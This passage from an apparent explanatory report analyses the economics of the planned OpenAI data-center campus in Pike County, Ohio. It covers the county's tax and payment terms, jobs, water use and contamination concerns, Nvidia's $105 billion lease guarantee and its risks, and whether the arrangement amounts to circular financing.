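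The payments look large for a county of about 27,000 people. With every building running, they would total $92 million a year, or roughly $3,400 per resident. But they are small relative to the cost of the buildings. Including the early money, SB Energy would pay an average of $5.9 million per building per year. An illustrative property tax of 1.5% of market value would raise that amount from a building worth about $390 million, while SB Energy's spending plans imply a cost of around $9.2 billion per building.

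The taxable value would probably be well below the construction cost, because much of that cost is for generators, cooling systems and other equipment that might not count as real estate. But even if the county valued a building at only $3 billion, the ordinary tax would be $45 million a year, almost eight times the payment. The yearly payment also stays flat in the published schedule, so with 3% inflation, the fifteenth payment on a building would buy about a third less than the first.

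The exemption would end before OpenAI's 20-year leases do, so ordinary property tax would apply to each building for roughly the last five years. The gas plants and transmission lines get no exemption under the term sheet. They could add to the county's tax base, although the federal government is due to own part of the gas plants, and federal property is usually exempt.

Officials in neighboring Scioto County have proposed a smaller exemption than Pike County's, sparing a $1 billion data center 75% of the tax on new construction, according to Scioto County Daily News' *Data center debate draws another full house as commissioners double down*. Loudoun County, Virginia, taxes data centers more fully, and they now provide a major share of its property-tax revenue, partly because Virginia taxes the equipment as well as the buildings, according to Central Pines Regional Council's *Defining Data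 Centers* (2026). But Loudoun is a wealthy suburb of Washington with many data centers, and Pike County may not have been able to attract one on the same terms.

### The $300 million for construction financing

SB Energy would also pay $100 million each time it secured construction financing for the first, third and fifth buildings. It would owe the money even if the buildings weren't finished, provided that a new Pike County port authority, a public development agency, exempted all construction materials from sales tax.

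This money would mostly go to places that get no PILOT payments. Of each $100 million, $49 million would go to the county's general fund, $20 million to the Pike 2040 Foundation, and $5 million each to two school districts and three villages. The remaining $6 million is enough to give twelve townships $500,000 each.

The county could lose more from this exchange than it gains. At an illustrative county sales tax of 1.5%, it would give up $300 million if SB Energy bought $20 billion of taxable materials, which is about 13% of the campus's estimated $157 billion construction cost. If SB Energy bought more, the county would lose more than $300 million. The state would lose more than the county, since it receives most of Ohio's sales tax.

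### The sales-tax guarantee

The largest and least certain item is a guarantee of $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion in sales tax on the computers. Ohio can exempt data-center equipment from state and county sales tax, and SB Energy is discussing its position with the state. If SB Energy got an exemption, it would still pay Pike County $5.9 million to $8.8 million a year for each operating building, for 15 years. The county says the conditions are still under consideration.

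Ohio has become less willing to grant these exemptions. The state had projected that they would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, but they cost nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, according to Seattle DJC's *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers as tech firms face pressure* (2026). Including local taxes, companies saved about $2 billion last year, according to Stein's *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break* (2026), written for Policy Matters Ohio, a research group that wants the break cut back. In June, Governor Mike DeWine temporarily suspended approvals of new exemptions. A bipartisan bill to end them had its first hearing in the state Senate in November but is unlikely to pass, according to The Columbus Focal's *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026).

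Pike County might receive much more money if the state refused. The first full set of chips for the campus could cost about $350 billion. A 1.5% county tax on that would raise $5.3 billion, more than twice the top of the guaranteed range, and OpenAI would owe tax again each time it replaced the hardware. However, the state's 5.75% tax would add another $20 billion to the first purchase, which would give OpenAI a strong reason to put some of the chips in another state.

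### What depends on finished buildings?

| Payment | Amount | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Early PILOT payments | $120 million | Signing, then fixed dates through 2029 |
| Project coordination fund | $2 million, plus up to $4 million | Signing, then refills as the county spends it |
| Upfront capital | $300 million | Financing for buildings 1, 3 and 5, and a sales-tax exemption on materials |
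| Annual PILOT payments | $1.38 billion | Buildings in operation |
| Sales-tax guarantee | $1.5–2.25 billion | Buildings in operation, and terms still under discussion |

Almost 90% or more of the package therefore depends on buildings that are running. The next table shows what the county and its neighbors would receive if SB Energy stopped building early. It leaves out the coordination fund and assumes that every completed building runs for 15 years, SB Energy arranges no financing for buildings it doesn't complete, and the port authority approves the exemption.

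| Buildings completed | PILOT | Upfront capital | Sales-tax guarantee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 million | Nothing | Nothing | $120 million |
| 2 | $282 million | $100 million | $176–265 million | $559–647 million |
| 9 | $851 million | $300 million | $0.8–1.2 billion | $1.9–2.3 billion |
| 17 | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $1.5–2.25 billion | $3.3–4.1 billion |

The last row is close to the $3 billion to $4 billion in Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026). The third row is probably a better guide for the county's planning, because Nvidia's guarantee currently covers nine buildings. Even those nine need power plants that have not been built.

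The county would also share the risk that OpenAI fails. If OpenAI left and a building stood empty, SB Energy could argue that the building was no longer operational and that it owed no payment. The county has no claim of its own under Nvidia's guarantee. A definitive agreement could protect the county by requiring payments on any completed building, whether or not it had a tenant.

### The $80 million community fund

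SB Energy and OpenAI have each promised $40 million to a community fund, separately from the term sheet. In the August announcement, SB Energy (2026) lists affordable energy, workforce training and economic development among the fund's purposes. OpenAI says residents' priorities will shape its half of the money. Neither company made its contribution conditional on finished buildings, but neither gave payment dates.

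OpenAI describes the total benefit to Pike County and Ohio as more than $160 million. Over half of that is $84 million in credits for Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI is offering $100 in credits to each of about 844,000 students across the state, so very little of the $84 million will reach Pike County.

### Jobs

OpenAI expects the project to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent jobs. The permanent jobs would pay an average of about $110,000 a year, according to the term sheet, for a total payroll of $275 million. The county attributes the number of permanent jobs and the salary to the company, and none of the payments in the tables above depends on meeting those figures.

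The county's lawyer spoke of 25,000 to 30,000 construction workers, but neither he nor OpenAI made clear whether the numbers are a peak or a count of everyone hired over six years. If they are a peak, the workforce would be about as large as the county's population, so most workers would have to come from elsewhere and would need housing, roads and emergency services. The campus has a memorandum with a national federation of building-trades unions, which makes the jobs more likely to pay well but doesn't reserve them for local people.

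There is little direct evidence on whether promises like these come true. SB Energy has no operating data centers whose job numbers could be checked, and the Loudoun figures cover only taxes. The Scioto County proposal is another promise to compare, with 50 or more permanent jobs in a $1 billion project. The Pike County campus would have about 147 per building, but each building would cost about nine times as much. By that comparison, 2,500 jobs isn't an extravagant promise, although both forecasts could be too high.

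OpenAI has promised a yearly public report on local hiring, water use and energy use. Residents could use it to check the job figures, provided it separates permanent employees from contractors and local people from newcomers.

### The old uranium plant

The Portsmouth plant enriched uranium during the Cold War, raising the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. It employed thousands of people over several decades, and its shutdown in the early 2000s hurt the regional economy (Sabin, *What the PORTSfuture holds*, 2023). The 3,777-acre site is also attracting new nuclear work. In January, the uranium company Centrus received $900 million in federal funding to expand enrichment there (Ohio University, *PORTSfuture groundwork continues to pay off with job growth*, 2026).

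The Department of Energy is still removing radioactive and chemical contamination, and will probably continue into the 2030s. Building a data center could disturb what is already in the ground, though the data center itself wouldn't add radioactive waste.

Groundwater under the old plant contains plumes of trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent that can cause cancer. On November 20, in comments on SB Energy's water-quality application, Ohio's environmental agency warned that pumping groundwater nearby "could pull the plumes off-site", according to Salley (2026), in *‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’*. Pumping lowers the water level around a well, and the surrounding groundwater then flows toward it. Builders often pump water out of deep foundations, so SB Energy could move the plumes even if it never used a well for its water supply. The agency didn't report that any plume had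 moved.

Four days later, the Department of Energy told an SB Energy affiliate that some air monitors and six groundwater monitoring wells now stood on land the developer had bought. The department will remove or abandon them unless the developer gives permission to keep them there. SB Energy could easily resolve this by agreeing to let them stay, and it has good reason to, because residents would find it hard to trust a project that had caused them to lose their monitoring.

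### Water and farmland

Once the closed cooling loop is filled, OpenAI expects the data center to use about as much water as an office building with the same number of people. If 2,500 workers each used an illustrative 15 gallons a day, the total would be under 40,000 gallons a day. OpenAI says it will publish its own figure when the site design is final.

This promise doesn't cover the gas plants, whose water use could matter far more. If they used evaporative cooling towers, at roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, they would consume about 38 million gallons a day while supplying 8 gigawatts. Air cooling would avoid most of that water use but make the plants somewhat less efficient.

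*A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reports that SB Energy's permit application put the buildings on private land, mostly farmland to the north and east of the old plant. The federal Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) lists two data-center buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land, with the review due to finish on January 29, 2027. Forster also argues that a data center at the old plant would change less than one in open country, because the plant was itself a huge industrial site that used a lot of power and water. This argument is weakest for the buildings on private land, which are likely to come first.

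The choice of land also affects the value of the tax deal. SB Energy would owe no property tax on the old plant site because the federal government owns it. A PILOT for a building there could therefore be a gain for the county. On private land, the county would give up tax it could otherwise collect.

### Support and opposition

Local supporters mainly talk about jobs and young people. In a statement published by SB Energy, county commissioner Tony Montgomery said he hopes the campus will let the county's children stay, find good work and buy homes. SB Energy also published praise from state legislators and Senator Bernie Moreno. The company chose these quotes, but the hope is easy to understand in a county that lost its largest employer.

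About 100 people filled the room for the November 24 comment session. Residents spoke of contaminated land, relatives who had died of cancer, letters from land buyers, noise and water. The meeting suggests more discontent than reporters found in the summer, though not an organized campaign. Opposition is better organized at the state level, where rural residents filed a petition in March for a constitutional ban on very large data centers, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*.

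The way the commissioners approved the term sheet has also drawn criticism. Negotiators finished it at 1:30 a.m. on the day of the vote, and the presiding commissioner said the board was seeing the whole document for the first time. The haste did limited harm because the commissioners can still change or reject the terms, but they will find it harder to ask for much more after voting for them.

Refusing the deal might not stop the campus. A Scioto County commissioner told residents that the board there doesn't control the land, zoning or permits for that county's data center, and decides only whether to offer an incentive. If Pike County's position is similar, SB Energy could build on private land without an agreement and pay ordinary property tax. That gives the commissioners some bargaining power, because SB Energy has already signed leases with OpenAI for all 17 buildings and moving would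 be costly.

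## What does Nvidia stand to gain and lose?

The contract caps Nvidia's potential losses as guarantor in Ohio at $105 billion but doesn't limit its potential earnings there. Nvidia could survive paying the full amount at today's profits. The greater danger is that it would have to pay after its profits had fallen.

### What exclusivity is worth

The buildings that Nvidia backs must use its computing designs for at least 20 years, so Nvidia could sell several full sets of hardware for the same site. It expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each set. Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the current quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of products. At a margin of 70%, the first set would bring in $105 billion to $140 billion in gross profit, which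 is at least as much as the cap on the guarantee.

The timing also helps Nvidia, because its guarantee on a building generally takes effect when the lease begins, which is also when OpenAI needs computers for it. Nvidia would therefore probably have sold one set of hardware for a building before it could face a large claim on that building's guarantee. Its gross profit on the hardware would average $11.7 billion to $15.6 billion per building, compared with an average guarantee of about $11.7 billion. This protection would be much weaker if Nvidia had lent OpenAI the money for the chips, because a default would then cause losses on both the loan and the guarantee.

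However, Nvidia would have sold some of this hardware without the guarantee. Only the additional sales count as a gain from the deal, and nobody outside the companies can measure them. OpenAI might have put the same chips in another data center. If Microsoft had taken the Ohio site, it would probably have bought many Nvidia chips too, while Google might have bought far fewer because it designs its own.

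Exclusivity stops OpenAI from installing a competitor's chips, but it doesn't require OpenAI to keep upgrading. Nvidia says only that each generation "could represent" the $150 billion to $200 billion. The first set of hardware is the most likely sale, because the buildings are useless to OpenAI without it.

### The $600 billion projection

Nvidia projects that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments will amount to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, or 16 if it extends its support in Ohio. It values the whole opportunity at roughly $600 billion through 2030 but doesn't make clear which number of gigawatts that assumes. Applying the Ohio estimate of $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt gives these totals:

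| Nvidia computing for OpenAI | At $35 billion per gigawatt | At $47 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 12 gigawatts | $420 billion | $560 billion |
| 16 gigawatts | $560 billion | $750 billion |

At these prices, 12 gigawatts would come to slightly less than $600 billion, so the projection seems to include either higher prices at other sites or at least part of the extension, which Nvidia hasn't agreed to. OpenAI doesn't expect to finish the Ohio campus until 2032, so some of the hardware for its second half would probably arrive too late to count toward the projection.

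The projection can come true only if OpenAI's other data centers also open on time with enough electricity, someone finances the chips, and OpenAI keeps choosing Nvidia at sites where it is free to buy from others. If OpenAI had received none of the hardware by August 2026, Nvidia would need to sell OpenAI about $135 billion worth a year, more than two and a half times OpenAI's current annualized revenue.

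OpenAI wouldn't have to pay that much each year, because cloud companies or leasing companies could buy the chips and charge OpenAI over time. This may also explain how Nvidia's projection fits with OpenAI's statement to investors in June that it had committed about $600 billion to AI infrastructure of all kinds through 2030. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, even if OpenAI is still paying for it in 2035. But the companies buying the chips would need to believe that OpenAI could pay.

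The projection is also large compared with what AI labs buy now. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, estimates that the major labs will account for about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes. That would be roughly $60 billion if Nvidia's fourth quarter matches its forecast. To meet the projection, OpenAI alone would have to buy more than twice that amount each year. Kress's figure may leave out chips that cloud companies buy to serve the labs, however.

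The first set of Ohio hardware would bring in a small share of Nvidia's revenue, despite the size of the guarantee. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year, as Kerravala reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). That implies about $740 billion. If Nvidia sold the hardware evenly over three years, it would bring in $50 billion to $67 billion a year, or 7% to 9% of that amount.

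### Could Nvidia afford to pay?

The table compares the $105 billion cap with Nvidia's finances. The income figures come from its November results, and the July figures come from the balance sheet Nvidia (2026) published in August.

| Measure | Amount | The cap by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, quarter to October 25 | $115.8 billion | 91% |
| Operating income, same quarter | $77.5 billion | 1.4 times |
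| Net income, same quarter | $65.3 billion | 1.6 times |
| Cash and marketable debt securities, July 26 | $56.6 billion | 1.9 times |
| Debt, July 26 | $33.4 billion | 3.1 times |
| Shareholders' equity, July 26 | $229.0 billion | 46% |

Nvidia couldn't have paid the $105 billion cap from the cash and debt securities it held in July, but it could have earned that much in about five months at its October-quarter rate of profit. It could also have stopped buying back shares. Buybacks and dividends totaled $28.1 billion that quarter, so less than a year of them would cover the cap.

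Nvidia could not raise the cash as quickly as its profit suggests. In the first half of its fiscal year, it reported $118.0 billion in net income but only $69.9 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and buying equipment. The gap arose partly because customers owed Nvidia $24.6 billion more in July than in January, and because $23.7 billion of its pretax income came from gains on shares in other companies, which it hadn't necessarily sold. At the first-half rate, Nvidia would need about nine months of free cash flow to pay the full cap.

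Nvidia probably wouldn't have to pay everything at once, but these comparisons still understate its risk. They use profits from a boom in 2026, whereas its exposure in Ohio would be largest around the end of 2030, and nobody knows what Nvidia will be earning then.

### Guarantees and supply commitments

Nvidia's maximum exposure under all its guarantees rose from $108.5 billion in August to $118 billion on October 25, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio guarantee accounted for $105 billion on both dates, so the other guarantees almost quadrupled in one quarter, from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion.

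Nvidia had paid nothing under any of these guarantees by October 25, but that is weak evidence that they are safe. The Ohio guarantees haven't taken effect yet, so OpenAI has had no chance to default on the leases they cover.

Nvidia has promised its suppliers much more than it has guaranteed for its customers. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the same quarter, according to secwatch.observer. These are agreements to buy chips, memory and other components, or reserve factory capacity to make them. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Subtracting the supply commitments leaves $150 billion, which is enough to include the guarantees, but it isn't clear that it does.

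Nvidia's guarantees and supply commitments carry different risks. Nvidia expects to pay nothing under the guarantees. It expects to pay its suppliers, but in return it gets components that it can sell at a profit. If customers stopped buying, Nvidia could be left with components it couldn't use. Losing 27% of the value of its supply commitments would cost as much as paying the Ohio guarantee up to its cap.

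These commitments also help explain why Nvidia wants to secure sites, because the chips need powered buildings to go into. The $390 billion equals more than three years of product costs at the October quarter's rate, or a little under two years' worth if sales grow as Nvidia forecasts. Nvidia describes the Ohio deal as an extension of how it manages its supply chain, securing scarce inputs when it can see demand coming. That is a sensible reason to want the site, but it means the commitments and the Ohio deal are both large bets on the same forecast of demand.

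### How accountants treat the guarantee

Under American accounting rules, a company that issues a guarantee generally records a liability equal to the guarantee's fair value, roughly what an unrelated company would charge to take on the same risk. It also has to allow for the credit losses it expects. Nvidia therefore doesn't have to record a $105 billion debt, but it must disclose the most it could owe in the notes to its accounts, even if it is very unlikely to pay.

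For example, if an unrelated company would charge $10 billion to guarantee the leases, Nvidia would initially record about $10 billion as a liability and disclose the $105 billion maximum separately. The recorded liability could later grow if OpenAI's finances worsened.

A guarantee that isn't yet in force is harder to classify. If Nvidia treats the guarantee as starting with each lease, it would have no Ohio guarantee to record until 2028, although it would still have to tell investors about its commitment. If it treats the guarantee as starting at signing, it would have to estimate its fair value now. Nvidia and its auditor have to decide which treatment applies based on the details of the contract.

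Investors can't yet see how Nvidia accounts for the deal. The July balance sheet predates it by three weeks, and the quarterly report for the period to October 25 should be the first to include it. Nvidia told regulators on December 4 that this report would be late because of material weaknesses in its controls, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). A material weakness is a flaw in a company's checks serious enough that a major error could get through. The $118 billion total comes from financial commentary Nvidia filed with its November results, not from a completed quarterly report.

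Nvidia also told investors to stop relying on its earlier assessment of its controls and on the related opinion of its auditor, PwC. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia said senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone". Nvidia had found no resulting errors in its published financial statements, according to *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (Open Magazine, 2026). The board is investigating undisclosed ties involving senior executives, not the guarantees.

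There is no particular reason to doubt the $118 billion cap, which is written into a contract and is easy to check. Weak controls are more of a problem for the guarantee's fair value, because it depends on estimates of OpenAI's chance of default and the future rent of a site with no close precedent.

### An expected-loss example

An expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI has a 20% chance of defaulting and Nvidia would lose half the cap if it did.

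20% × 50% × $105 billion = $10.5 billion

That is about two weeks of Nvidia's net income at the October rate. It is also small compared with the possible gain. If the first set of Ohio hardware brings in $105 billion to $140 billion in gross profit, Nvidia would cover this expected loss even if only 8% to 10% of those sales were additional. (This ignores taxes and the years between the sales and any payment.)

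The answer changes a lot with the inputs:

| Invented chance of default | Lose 25% of the cap | Lose 50% | Lose 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.6 billion | $5.3 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 20% | $5.3 billion | $10.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| 40% | $10.5 billion | $21.0 billion | $31.5 billion |

The table somewhat overstates the losses because it uses the full cap, and the guarantee will be near its maximum for only a few years. Even in the bottom-right corner, the expected loss is less than half of Nvidia's quarterly profit. On these numbers, the deal looks good for Nvidia.

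### Why the average understates the danger

In the first example, Nvidia would pay either nothing or $52.5 billion, never $10.5 billion. This matters because Nvidia has one very large guarantee for one tenant. If it had hundreds of small guarantees for unrelated customers, the good and bad outcomes would roughly balance.

The reason for a default matters even more, because SB Energy would recover much less if OpenAI defaulted in a general slump than if it defaulted after losing its customers to a competitor. The next example keeps the total chance of default at 20% but splits it evenly between these two causes. Again, all the inputs are invented.

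| What happens | Chance | Share of the cap lost | Nvidia pays | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps paying | 80% | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| A competitor takes OpenAI's customers | 10% | 20% | $21 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Demand for AI collapses | 10% | 80% | $84 billion | $8.4 billion |

The expected loss is still $10.5 billion, but four-fifths of it now comes from a collapse in demand, which would also reduce Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's operating income is running at about $310 billion a year. If that halved, the $84 billion payment would take more than half of that year's operating income.

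Nvidia's other risks would get worse at the same time. It would have to honor supply agreements made for a larger market. Its smaller guarantees cover other companies in the AI industry, some of which might default too. In July it held $93.9 billion in shares of other companies, including AI businesses whose value would probably fall. Nvidia might then need to borrow, and lenders would charge it more than they do today.

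An insurer facing this pattern would charge more than the expected loss, because it would have to pay when money was hardest to raise. Nvidia's shareholders should likewise treat the guarantee as costing more than its expected loss, because they already lose money if demand for AI falls, and the guarantee increases that risk.

But in a slump, Nvidia would lose more from falling income than from the guarantee. If operating income fell to half its current rate for two years, Nvidia would earn $310 billion less, nearly four times the payment in the example. The guarantee would add to the damage, but it probably wouldn't bankrupt Nvidia if the company entered the slump with little debt. That conclusion will become less certain if Nvidia keeps borrowing, extends its support to the rest of the campus and issues many more guarantees.

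### Could another tenant use the site?

In its essay on the deal, Nvidia responds to the worry that the campus could sit empty by arguing that the capacity "can be resold to another qualified tenant". Nvidia's computing is widely used, and its CUDA software gives developers a common platform, so a cloud company, another AI lab or an ordinary business could take over from OpenAI without rewriting all its programs.

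The size of Nvidia's market supports this argument. If Nvidia's data-center sales grow as it forecasts, and each gigawatt costs about as much as in Ohio, customers will install 15 to 20 gigawatts of its hardware in the next fiscal year. The nine Ohio buildings would hold about three months' worth of that hardware. In a market growing that fast, SB Energy could probably find replacement tenants, though filling all nine buildings might take a while.

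However, an OpenAI bankruptcy would leave more than one campus without a tenant. Nvidia estimates that OpenAI has already committed to about 12 gigawatts, nearly three times the guaranteed capacity in Ohio. If all those payments stopped, Oracle and other suppliers would be looking for new customers at the same time as SB Energy. The market might absorb 12 gigawatts, which is seven to ten months of forecast installations, if AI were still growing. But rents would probably fall in the meantime, which would increase Nvidia's payment.

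Contracts signed elsewhere in the industry are only partly reassuring, because some of the demand behind them would disappear if OpenAI failed. EconoTimes reports a cloud backlog of $2.5 trillion, which suggests that many customers want computing capacity, but OpenAI is one of the biggest, with about $320 billion of contracts at Oracle alone.

Nvidia's argument about CUDA also applies more to the computers than to the buildings. The guarantee covers what SB Energy can earn from the buildings and their power, and SB Energy won't own the chips. If OpenAI's chip lenders removed the chips, a new tenant would have to buy its own hardware. The site could reopen sooner if the lenders left them in place, and CUDA would then make it easier to find someone to use them.

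Nvidia's reply also does little to address fears of a general slump, because flexibility makes a product easier to resell only if there are buyers.

### How lenders and shareholders see it

Nvidia's shareholders would benefit from decades of extra chip sales, while its lenders would face a slightly higher risk of not being repaid. This may explain why the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt rose in July even though Morningstar, which takes a shareholder's view, argued that such guarantees would help Nvidia sell more equipment.

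Nvidia could borrow easily before the Ohio talks became public. It raised $24.9 billion of debt in the quarter that ended on July 26, according to its August results. The Journal reported the talks the day that quarter ended, so the lenders had agreed to their terms without knowing that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion, and their willingness to lend doesn't show that they approved of the guarantee.

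A credit rating agency can count a guarantee as debt even when the company doesn't. If an agency counted the entire $105 billion, Nvidia's July debt would rise from $33 billion to about $138 billion. That would equal less than six months of operating income at the October rate.

S&P downgraded Oracle partly over its dependence on OpenAI. Oracle's debt and off-balance-sheet lease obligations total $428 billion, or about 20 years of operating profit. Nvidia is in a far stronger position, but the downgrade suggests that a rating agency would look beyond Nvidia's balance sheet and pay close attention to how much it depends on OpenAI. The agency would probably worry more about further guarantees on the same scale than about the $105 billion alone.

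Nvidia's share price is no longer a good guide to what investors think of the Ohio guarantee. The shares had fallen more than 36% in the month before its November results, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*. Technology shares were falling generally, and Nvidia had just lost its chief executive. Investors may also have become more worried about the guarantee, but we can't tell how much from the fall in the share price.

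### Nvidia's other sites

The Ohio guarantee is part of Nvidia's wider effort to secure data centers for its chips. The amounts below can't simply be added together, because some are money Nvidia has invested and others are payments it may never have to make.

| Commitment | Amount | How Nvidia could lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio guarantee | Up to $105 billion | OpenAI defaults and the buildings earn too little |
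| Other guarantees | About $13 billion | A partner defaults |
| Future leases it expects to pass on | $20 billion, as listed in August | Nobody takes over the leases |
| SB Energy shares | $1.5 billion paid, $1.5 billion due with the IPO | The shares lose value |
| Lancium shares | $2 billion, plus up to $1 billion | The shares lose value |

Lancium develops land and power for data centers, including the campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle and OpenAI use. Nvidia has agreed to pay $2 billion for a stake of roughly 20%, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *Nvidia to Invest Up to $3 Billion in Blackstone-Backed Power Firm Behind Stargate*. It would invest another $1 billion, raising its stake to around 30%, as more of Lancium's campuses reached thresholds such as connecting to the grid. The deal values Lancium at about $10 billion, including its debt and the new money.

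Nvidia wants both Lancium's power and the Ohio site because its customers can't use its chips without electricity. But it can lose no more than the $3 billion it invests in Lancium, which is less than 3% of the Ohio cap, and it would profit if Lancium became more valuable. Nvidia limits its risk further by releasing the last $1 billion only as Lancium makes progress.

Nvidia's investment in Lancium gives the developer money but doesn't promise its lenders that a tenant will pay. A stake of that size couldn't have replaced the Ohio guarantee, because SB Energy's main difficulty is borrowing against OpenAI's credit. The investment also does little to spread Nvidia's risk, since one of Lancium's best-known campuses serves OpenAI too.

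The smaller guarantees spread risk better, if the companies behind them don't all depend on the same few AI labs. EconoTimes has also reported that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars in credit support for a data center that the cloud company Nscale is developing for Anthropic. That would make Nvidia less dependent on OpenAI, which would help if OpenAI lost business to Anthropic but not if demand for both fell.

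### New leadership and the next guarantees

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia into the Ohio deal, is no longer there to manage it. Nvidia announced his resignation on November 12, according to Kerravala, and Oreskovic confirms in Fortune that Colette Kress became interim chief executive. Board chair Harvey Jones told investors that Huang had resigned after personal conduct that broke Nvidia's rules came to light. Huang later offered to return, but Jones said the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO".

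The resignation doesn't affect the guarantee, because it binds Nvidia rather than its chief executive. Kress knows the deal well, having signed the August filing that disclosed it. Kerravala, an industry analyst, thinks Nvidia made a convincing case in November that it can carry out its existing plans without Huang but has yet to show who will decide its long-term direction. That matters in Ohio because Nvidia still has to decide whether to back the other eight buildings. If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia would also have to choose between taking over leases and paying for a shortfall.

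When Nvidia published its results on November 17, Kress said the company would have to pay on the guarantees only if certain partners defaulted and other conditions were met, and that it would remain selective about future financing, according to International Business Times. Nvidia had similarly said in August that it would be "strategic and disciplined" about securing sites and that most customers would continue to find their own.

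The first statement summarizes the contract accurately. The second is harder to judge because Nvidia hasn't published a limit on its total guarantees. Its guarantees outside Ohio grew by $9.5 billion in the quarter Kress was describing. That is modest for a company of Nvidia's size, but 12 more quarters of the same growth would add $114 billion, more than the Ohio cap.

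## Is this circular financing?

Nvidia's financing of OpenAI is partly circular. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's money comes back to it as revenue. The Ohio guarantee works differently, because Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults, and any payment would go to SB Energy. But the guarantee exposes Nvidia to OpenAI's failure far more than the investment does, and central banks are mainly worried about that kind of exposure.

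### What the term means

In circular financing, a supplier funds or backs customers whose spending returns to it as revenue. It is a form of vendor financing, an old and usually harmless practice. When a carmaker lends a nurse the money to buy one of its cars, that money returns to the carmaker as revenue, but the nurse repays the loan from hospital wages. The practice becomes dangerous when customers have too little outside income to repay, or when the supplier's sales come to depend on its own lending.

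The Federal Reserve discussed circular financing in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 13. According to 樊's (2026) Chinese summary, *美联储重磅报告*, GPU makers often guarantee the residual value of GPUs used as collateral, which helps AI companies buy those GPUs. GPU makers and large cloud companies also often buy shares in the smaller companies, and the Fed calls the result a circular-financing dynamic. It warns that the companies giving this support could be much more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

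The Ohio deal doesn't match that description exactly. Nvidia is guaranteeing the value of the buildings and their power, and the borrower will be SB Energy, which buys no GPUs. Nvidia's support for small cloud companies fits more closely, as does the residual-value support it may offer through its August financing platforms.

Staff at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, use a broader definition. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) say a circular structure emerges when financing and commercial relationships overlap, as when a supplier also invests in a company that buys from it. Nvidia's relationship with OpenAI clearly meets that definition.

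Critics who call a deal circular may be making any of three claims:

- Returning money: the supplier's own cash comes back to it as sales.
- Inflated demand: customers order more than they would, or could, without the supplier's help, so orders make the market look stronger than it is.
- Contagion: the companies are so closely connected that one failure would spread to the others.

Each can be true without the others. A supplier could fund a customer that has plenty of buyers for its own product. The money would then return to the supplier, but the demand would be real. Two companies could also guarantee each other's debts without trading at all, and if one failed, it could still ruin the other.

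### Following the money

The table lists the main payments connected to the Ohio campus. The rent figure is the earlier estimate for the nine buildings Nvidia is backing, and the construction loan figure is based on the assumption that SB Energy borrows 80% of the cost of those buildings.

| Link | Amount | Type | Does it reach Nvidia as revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys OpenAI shares | $30 billion | Cash | Yes, to the extent that OpenAI spends it on Nvidia chips |
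| Nvidia buys SB Energy shares | $1.5 billion, and $1.5 billion with the IPO | Cash | No |
| Nvidia guarantees the Ohio leases | Up to $105 billion | Contingent | No |
| OpenAI pays rent to SB Energy | About $10 billion a year | Cash, starting in 2028 | No |
| OpenAI buys the first set of chips | $150–200 billion | Cash or credit, starting around 2028 | Yes |
| Customers pay OpenAI | About $50 billion a year now | Cash from outside the group | Yes, to the extent that OpenAI spends it on Nvidia chips |
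| Lenders finance the buildings | About $66 billion | Loans from outside the group | No |
| Lenders finance the chips | Not agreed | Loans from outside the group | Yes |

Nvidia's purchase of OpenAI shares is the clearest example of circular financing. If OpenAI spent the whole $30 billion on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would get its cash back and report $30 billion in revenue. At a gross margin of 70%, the hardware would have cost $9 billion to make, and Nvidia would in effect have swapped it for shares it had valued at $30 billion. That is a very good trade if the shares hold their value. If they become worthless, Nvidia will have given the hardware away after reporting it as a sale.

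OpenAI doesn't have to spend the $30 billion on chips, and nobody can trace which dollars it uses for them. The sum is also small compared with OpenAI's needs. OpenAI's costs were about $21 billion in the third quarter, so $30 billion would last a little over four months. It would buy 15% to 20% of the first set of hardware for the nine buildings.

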